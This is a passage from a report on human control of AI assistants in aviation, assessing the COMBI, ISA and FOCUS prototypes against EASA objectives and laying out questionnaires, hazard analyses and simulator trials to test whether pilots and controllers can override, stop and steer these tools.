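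Steering adds a third kind of case. Suppose a crew ranks profitability first in COMBI, accepts an airport that leaves little spare fuel and has an accident. The recorded ranking could count against the captain, even if the airline had told its crews to use it. If the goals were locked, the captain could at least point out that somebody else chose them. A fair investigation would ask who set the ranking, how it affected the list of airports, and what the screen showed the crew at the time.

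Professional associations have long worried that their members will be held responsible for things they cannot control. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations holds that controllers should not be liable for inaccurate data if they cannot check it. The same reasoning would apply to a controller who relied on a landing prediction with no sign that it was uncertain. Pilots' associations, including the European Cockpit Association, oppose plans to leave one pilot alone at the controls of an airliner, and FOCUS's designers intended it for such a cockpit.

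An EASA survey found similar concerns among aviation professionals more widely. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds expressed reservations and that respondents named liability among the risks. According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, they accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility and human intervention. EASA's September 2026 conference paper suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible under advanced automation, but it does not answer the question.

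### Checking the three prototypes

The table applies the main demands to the published designs. It is a design check and cannot predict what an authority would decide.

| Question | COMBI | ISA | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user override it? | Yes, the crew chooses the airport | Yes, by voice clearance, even after the veto period | Yes, the pilot keeps all the controls |
| Can the user stop it quickly? | The crew can ignore it; no off switch described | Yes | Doubtful, because the switch is on a side tablet |
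| Can the user learn its aims? | Yes, from the scores | Partly; the short message gives a time or a cause | Mainly through training |
| Can the user correct its facts? | Not described | Partly, by adding strips | No way to correct the diagnosis |
| Can the user change its aims? | Yes | No | No |

Only the last row concerns steering, and neither Article 14 nor the EASA objectives described above would make a "no" there a failure.

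COMBI does well on override and explanation. Its weak point is the label "pilot cognitive comfort", since EASA wants explanations to be clear and unambiguous and pilots did not know what the label meant. The developers would also have to justify the adjustable ranking. The three aims can be ranked in only six orders, so the developers could test every order in every scenario and check that none allows an unsafe airport. They should agree the tool's level with EASA early, because the objectives on negotiation would apply at level 2B but not at 1B.

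There is a good case for keeping FOCUS's aims locked until the aircraft is steady. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations when a situation is time-critical, so pilots' failure to read the tablet does not by itself count against the design, provided they can get an explanation later. The off switch is a more serious problem, because putting it on that same tablet would be hard to defend under CS 25.1302, which requires controls to be accessible in a way that suits the urgency of the task.

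The red boxes may also need to change. EASA advises designers to avoid red in feedback to gestures, citing existing rules on its use for alerts and warnings. The same concern applies to a box that only shows the pilot where to look.

The locked diagnosis needs more justification than the locked aims. If FOCUS counts as Level 1, EASA's objective on changing the tool's picture of the situation does not apply, and an authority might accept the lock. The developers would still have to show what FOCUS does when a combination of failures falls outside the conditions they designed it for. EASA expects the system to detect when its inputs have left those conditions and to keep operation safe. FOCUS could do this by removing its boxes and alerting the pilot that it had stopped.

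ISA meets the basic requirement for human override, but its ten-second veto period is harder to defend if controllers often miss the changes. In its conference paper, EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the role expected of that person is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

That question also applies to ISA's locked goals, because they can force a busy controller to veto one proposal after another. The developers should count these vetoes in busy simulations, along with unwelcome changes that controllers miss. If there are many, the developers will need either a better reason for the lock or a limited setting such as the tie-break.

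The safety file could briefly justify ISA's minimum gap between aircraft by citing the separation rules that set it, but no such rule settles the tie-break. If the tower controller cannot make that choice, the file should state who can, how quickly the controller can reach them, and what evidence shows that the arrangement works when traffic is heavy.

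## Testing whether the limits on operators are right

A developer who locks ISA's tie-break, or lets crews rank COMBI's aims, needs evidence that operators can work safely within that limit. The tests that take the least effort should come first, because they can expose a bad limit before a simulator trial. For ISA, Stroeve and colleagues estimate that a questionnaire took six people one day, a chart of who does what took four people two days, a search for hazards took seven people one day, and the simulator trial took eight people about 90 days, including preparation and analysis.

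Kirwan and colleagues put the first three steps in that order. They want a designer, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the tool to work through these steps together.

### Five questions about control

The HAIKU questionnaire in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* has 165 requirements, phrased as questions, in eight areas from the design process to the organisation's readiness. The design team answers each question with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and gives a reason. Five of the questions are directly about what the operator can do to the assistant. Kirwan published the three teams' answers only for the second question below, so the answers in the other rows come from applying the questions to the published designs.

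| Can the operator… | FOCUS, during the emergency | COMBI | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjust the assistant's goals or their order? | No | Yes | No |
| modify its parameters to explore alternatives? | No | Yes, the goal priorities | No |
| alter what it optimizes? | No | Partly | No |
| reject a task? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| make the final call? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ISA gets a no on the first three questions, which are about steering the tool, and a yes on the last two, which are about overriding it. A total score would hide that difference. COMBI gets "partly" on the question of what it optimizes because the crew can put profitability first but cannot decide whether a missed connection counts against profitability.

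The answer can also depend on the setting, the person and the moment. If the engineer who installs ISA can change the time between flights but the controller cannot, "can the user modify the parameters?" has no single answer. A team testing its limits should therefore ask the five questions separately for each setting and name the person and the situation each time, as in "can the tower controller raise the time buffer during a rush?"

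A "no" answer needs a reason, but it is not necessarily a fault. Stroeve and colleagues describe a later version of the questionnaire, an app with 180 requirements. The reviewers applied 95 of them to ISA. When asked whether ISA shows the trade-offs it makes, the design team answered "no" because they thought reading them would demand too much of a busy controller. Stroeve and colleagues advise revisiting the "no" answers as the tool matures to see whether any creates a risk.

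A "yes" answer can overstate how well a tool works. The same team said that ISA alerts controllers who misunderstand it by blinking and showing an exclamation mark, but after the simulator trial, controllers asked the developers to clarify what these signals meant.

### Charting who does what, and when

The next step is a timeline called an operations sequence diagram, which shows side by side what is really happening, what the operator believes and what the software has calculated. The ISA diagram for an arrival flying too fast includes these two moments.

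| | At the start | Ten seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The arrival's speed calls for a new order | ISA begins to change the order |
| What the controller believes | ISA will help if needed | ISA has started to act |
| What the controller sees | The old order | A "resequencing" message, a blinking number and the arrival's speed in magenta |
| What the controller does | Nothing yet | Waits for the new order |

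At the start, the controller is relying on a sequence that no longer fits the traffic. An adjustable setting would not help, because the controller does not know that anything needs to change. Ten seconds later, the controller knows a change is needed but cannot yet judge the new sequence, because ISA is still computing it.

A team testing its limits on operators could add a row for what the operator can change at each moment, how long the change takes and how much time is left. For ISA, the row would show whether the veto period starts before the controller can see the complete new order. If it does, the controller might have only six or seven of the ten seconds to veto the order.

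### Searching for hazards in ISA

With the timeline in hand, the team can look for what might go wrong. Three methods are in use for HAIKU's tools:

- SHELL takes its name from software (which includes procedures), hardware, environment and "liveware" (people), and directs the team to weak points where these meet.
- In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a group takes each step in turn and uses guide words such as "not done" or "too late" to think of failures, their causes and possible safeguards.
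- In STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts map who controls what and look for commands that would be unsafe if someone gave them, left them out or mistimed them.

Kirwan and colleagues used SHELL to examine four situations in the tower. In the first, the controller disagrees with ISA's order and imposes another. ISA then has to adapt to the new order, and the controller has to keep track of what ISA does next. A test of this override should therefore continue for several minutes, to see whether ISA keeps proposing to reverse the decision.

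In the second, ISA loses its connection to the display, so the controller keeps seeing an old sequence. The veto and the off switch are useless unless the controller notices the fault, so the researchers wanted the connection's status to be always visible. The display could also remove the sequence numbers after a few seconds without an update.

The third situation is the unannounced flying-school traffic, which the controller has to add by hand before any sequence can be right. In the fourth, one controller takes over from another while ISA is changing the order and has to understand the sequence immediately. Any setting a colleague left on would make this harder.

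The HAZOP took place in Madrid between the first and second simulator trials. Three of the six participants were tower controllers who had already used ISA. For the guide words "not done", the group considered what would happen if ISA failed to detect a fast arrival. They expected the controller to reorder the aircraft anyway, though perhaps a little late. For "other than", they considered a false alarm, in which ISA reorders the traffic because of an arrival that is not too fast. They judged this more serious because it could damage trust and produce a dangerous order.

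That judgement holds only while controllers keep looking for fast arrivals themselves. A controller who has relied on ISA for months may check speeds less often, and the group's own table lists an unsafe landing sequence as a possible consequence of a missed fast arrival.

The HAZOP also led to a useful limit on the tool itself. Using the guide word "more than", the group considered rapidly growing traffic that sets off one new sequence after another. One proposed remedy was to restrict each change to three strips.

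The controllers ended the day confident that they could compensate for ISA's failures, but nobody has yet tested whether they would detect its errors. No data scientists took part, so the group examined what ISA shows and how controllers react, but not how faults arise inside the software.

Standard guide words can miss problems typical of AI. Slides from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2025), which do not necessarily reflect its policy, add "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". A team examining adjustable settings could also add "left on" and "set by someone else".

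### The same steps for a wrong priority in COMBI

dos Reis and colleagues chose STPA for COMBI, but the analysis was unfinished when they wrote in 2024, and they did not publish a list of hazards. An invented case can show what the steps might find.

A storm closes the destination airport. The first officer tries to put passenger comfort first but touches the wrong part of the triangle, so COMBI puts profitability first. The questionnaire would not reveal this problem, since it is still true that the crew can adjust the goals. The timeline would, because from that moment both pilots wrongly believe that the list puts comfort first. They could notice the mistake when COMBI shows the ranking, when they compare the airports' scores, or when they load the route.

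With SHELL, the team would look for conditions that make the mistake more likely or harder to catch. Turbulence could make the touchscreen hard to use. The captain might assume the first officer had checked the ranking, or an airline instruction to save money might make a list of cheap airports look normal. A HAZOP could then produce entries like these.

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible safeguard |
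|---|---|---|
| Other than | The crew selects the wrong aim | Write the order in words, and have the other pilot read it aloud |
| Left on | The ranking from an earlier diversion stays in force | Return to the default for each new event |
| Too late | The crew corrects the ranking after loading a route | Warn that the loaded route used the old ranking |
| Misinterpretation | The two pilots understand "pilot cognitive comfort" differently | Use a narrower label |

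An analyst using STPA would look for a command that is correct but goes on too long. For example, a crew might keep trying new rankings of airports while the aircraft burns fuel. If a default list stayed on the screen, the crew could stop adjusting at any time and still have airports to choose from.

Even with COMBI's fixed safety conditions, a wrong ranking could leave the aircraft with less spare fuel or strand its passengers in a town with no onward flights. Simulator trials could test whether crews would catch the mistake before that happened.

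### Simulator trials with wrong advice

ISA's final trial is a good model to build on. Eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years' experience each worked through a long scenario that peaked at 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They could choose whether to use ISA, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Stroeve and colleagues recommend deliberately adding wrong sequences to see whether controllers detect them.

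To test a limit, researchers also need two versions of the tool that differ only in that limit. For ISA, one version could lock the tie-break and the other could let the controller change it. For COMBI, one version could use a fixed ranking and the other could use the triangle. Each participant should use both versions, with half starting on each. The default should suit only some of the scenarios, because if it suits them all, the trial cannot reveal any harm from locking it.

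Wrong advice should be uncommon in the test. Participants who meet an error every five minutes will start checking everything, which operators are unlikely to do in their third year with a reliable tool. The errors should also vary. A recommendation to land on a closed runway tests whether the crew checks facts, but a poor trade-off between two safe airports is a much subtler test. Independent experts should decide in advance which advice is wrong.

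The researchers could then measure:

- correct overrides, the share of wrong proposals that operators reject
- mistaken overrides, the share of right proposals that operators reject
- missed changes, which operators cannot describe when the researchers pause the simulation and ask
- time from proposal to decision, with the time spent on settings recorded separately
- leftover settings, which operators carry into a new task that they no longer suit.

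The total number of overrides would be misleading. Suppose two groups of controllers each receive 200 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and each group rejects 34. The first group rejects 16 of the wrong proposals (80%) and 18 of the right ones (10%). The second rejects only 6 of the wrong proposals (30%) and 28 of the right ones (about 16%).

Leftover settings will appear only if the trial has at least two tasks in a row and the researchers don't restart the simulator between them, which would clear the settings. For example, a controller might favour departures while the taxiway is full, then face a quiet taxiway and a line of arrivals. The researchers would record whether the controller resets the preference, how long that takes, and how many aircraft wait unnecessarily in the meantime.

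### What no failures among 12 pilots means

Suppose 12 pilots each receive one wrong recommendation and all of them reject it. If every pilot has the same chance *p* of accepting it, the chance of seeing no failures among *n* pilots is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Pilots, one trial each, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
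|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Six pilots tried COMBI's mock-up and 12 used it in the simulator. Even if every pilot in a group of six rejected the bad advice, more than one in three pilots overall could still accept it. With a group of 12, the upper limit would be more than one in five, and a single failure would raise it to 34%. The calculation also assumes that the participants resemble the pilots who will use the tool, but volunteers may be more interested in technology than their colleagues.

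Giving each pilot several trials helps less than it seems to, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. If *n* pilots complete *m* trials each, and ρ is the correlation between one pilot's results, the trials are worth roughly

*n* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Twelve pilots with five trials each and a correlation of 0.5 provide about 20, not 60. With no failures, the upper limit would then be about 14%, whereas counting all 60 as independent would give 5%.

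Comparing two versions of a tool also takes more people than these projects have had. If 30% of operators accept a wrong proposal with one version and 10% with the other, researchers need about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having everyone use both versions can reduce that number, but eight or twelve participants will probably still be too few.

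Human trials therefore cannot show that a dangerous failure is as rare as aviation requires. Software can run every permitted setting through thousands of scenarios to check the safety limits. Stroeve and colleagues also suggest using a computer model of the runway, in which controllers' and pilots' reactions vary at random, to estimate how often aircraft would enter the runway when they should not. The small human trials are still worth running because they show how people misunderstand a setting and supply realistic reaction times for the model.

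### Signs that a limit is in the wrong place

If operators can change too little, they will tend to switch the tool off or work around it. A controller might veto ten proposals in an hour, each time to let a departure go first. A crew might enter false information, such as a runway closure, to rule out an airport it dislikes. A false input is worse than an unsuitable priority because it can cause errors in every later calculation.

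Operators also switch tools off for reasons that unlocking a parameter would not address. Some controllers, for example, turn ISA off to keep up their skills. Soon after an operator switches a tool off, researchers need to ask whether the operator wanted a different aim, had information that the tool lacked, or did not believe the tool.

If operators can change too many settings, they may choose inconsistent ones for the same traffic, or lose track of the traffic while adjusting them. Inconsistency matters more for some settings than others. Two COMBI crews can reasonably disagree about comfort and profit, but if two controllers choose very different time buffers for the same wind, at least one of them may be wrong.

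The German Aerospace Center's four-year LOKI project worked with companies and public authorities to develop AI assistants for pilots and controllers. *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that pilots wanted to know why a system recommended something and what its limitations were, so that they could check the advice against their own experience. If operators reject advice because they cannot see the reason for it, developers should improve the explanation before they unlock any settings.

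LOKI also tested a digital controller that carries out some tasks itself and agrees with the human controller on how to divide the work. In simulations, the pairs handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector of airspace. That gain could weaken the human's authority. If a sector's limit rose from 40 aircraft an hour to 50 because of the assistant, a controller who switched it off would be left alone with ten more aircraft an hour than the old limit allowed. The off switch should therefore be tested at the higher traffic level, with a sudden failure as well as a deliberate switch-off.

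The project concluded that trust develops gradually and that organisations should introduce these tools in steps. A short trial cannot show how habits will change. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests running simulations for months so that researchers can see when people stop checking a tool that is usually right. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that safety checks must continue throughout a system's life, because wrong assumptions about how people will interact with it often lead to breakdowns.

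A tower can also use the same measures after the tool enters service. It could unlock only the tie-break at first and record each change, how long it lasted and whether the next controller knew about it. If controllers often left the setting on after the taxiway had cleared, the tower could shorten the setting's expiry time before considering unlocking anything else.
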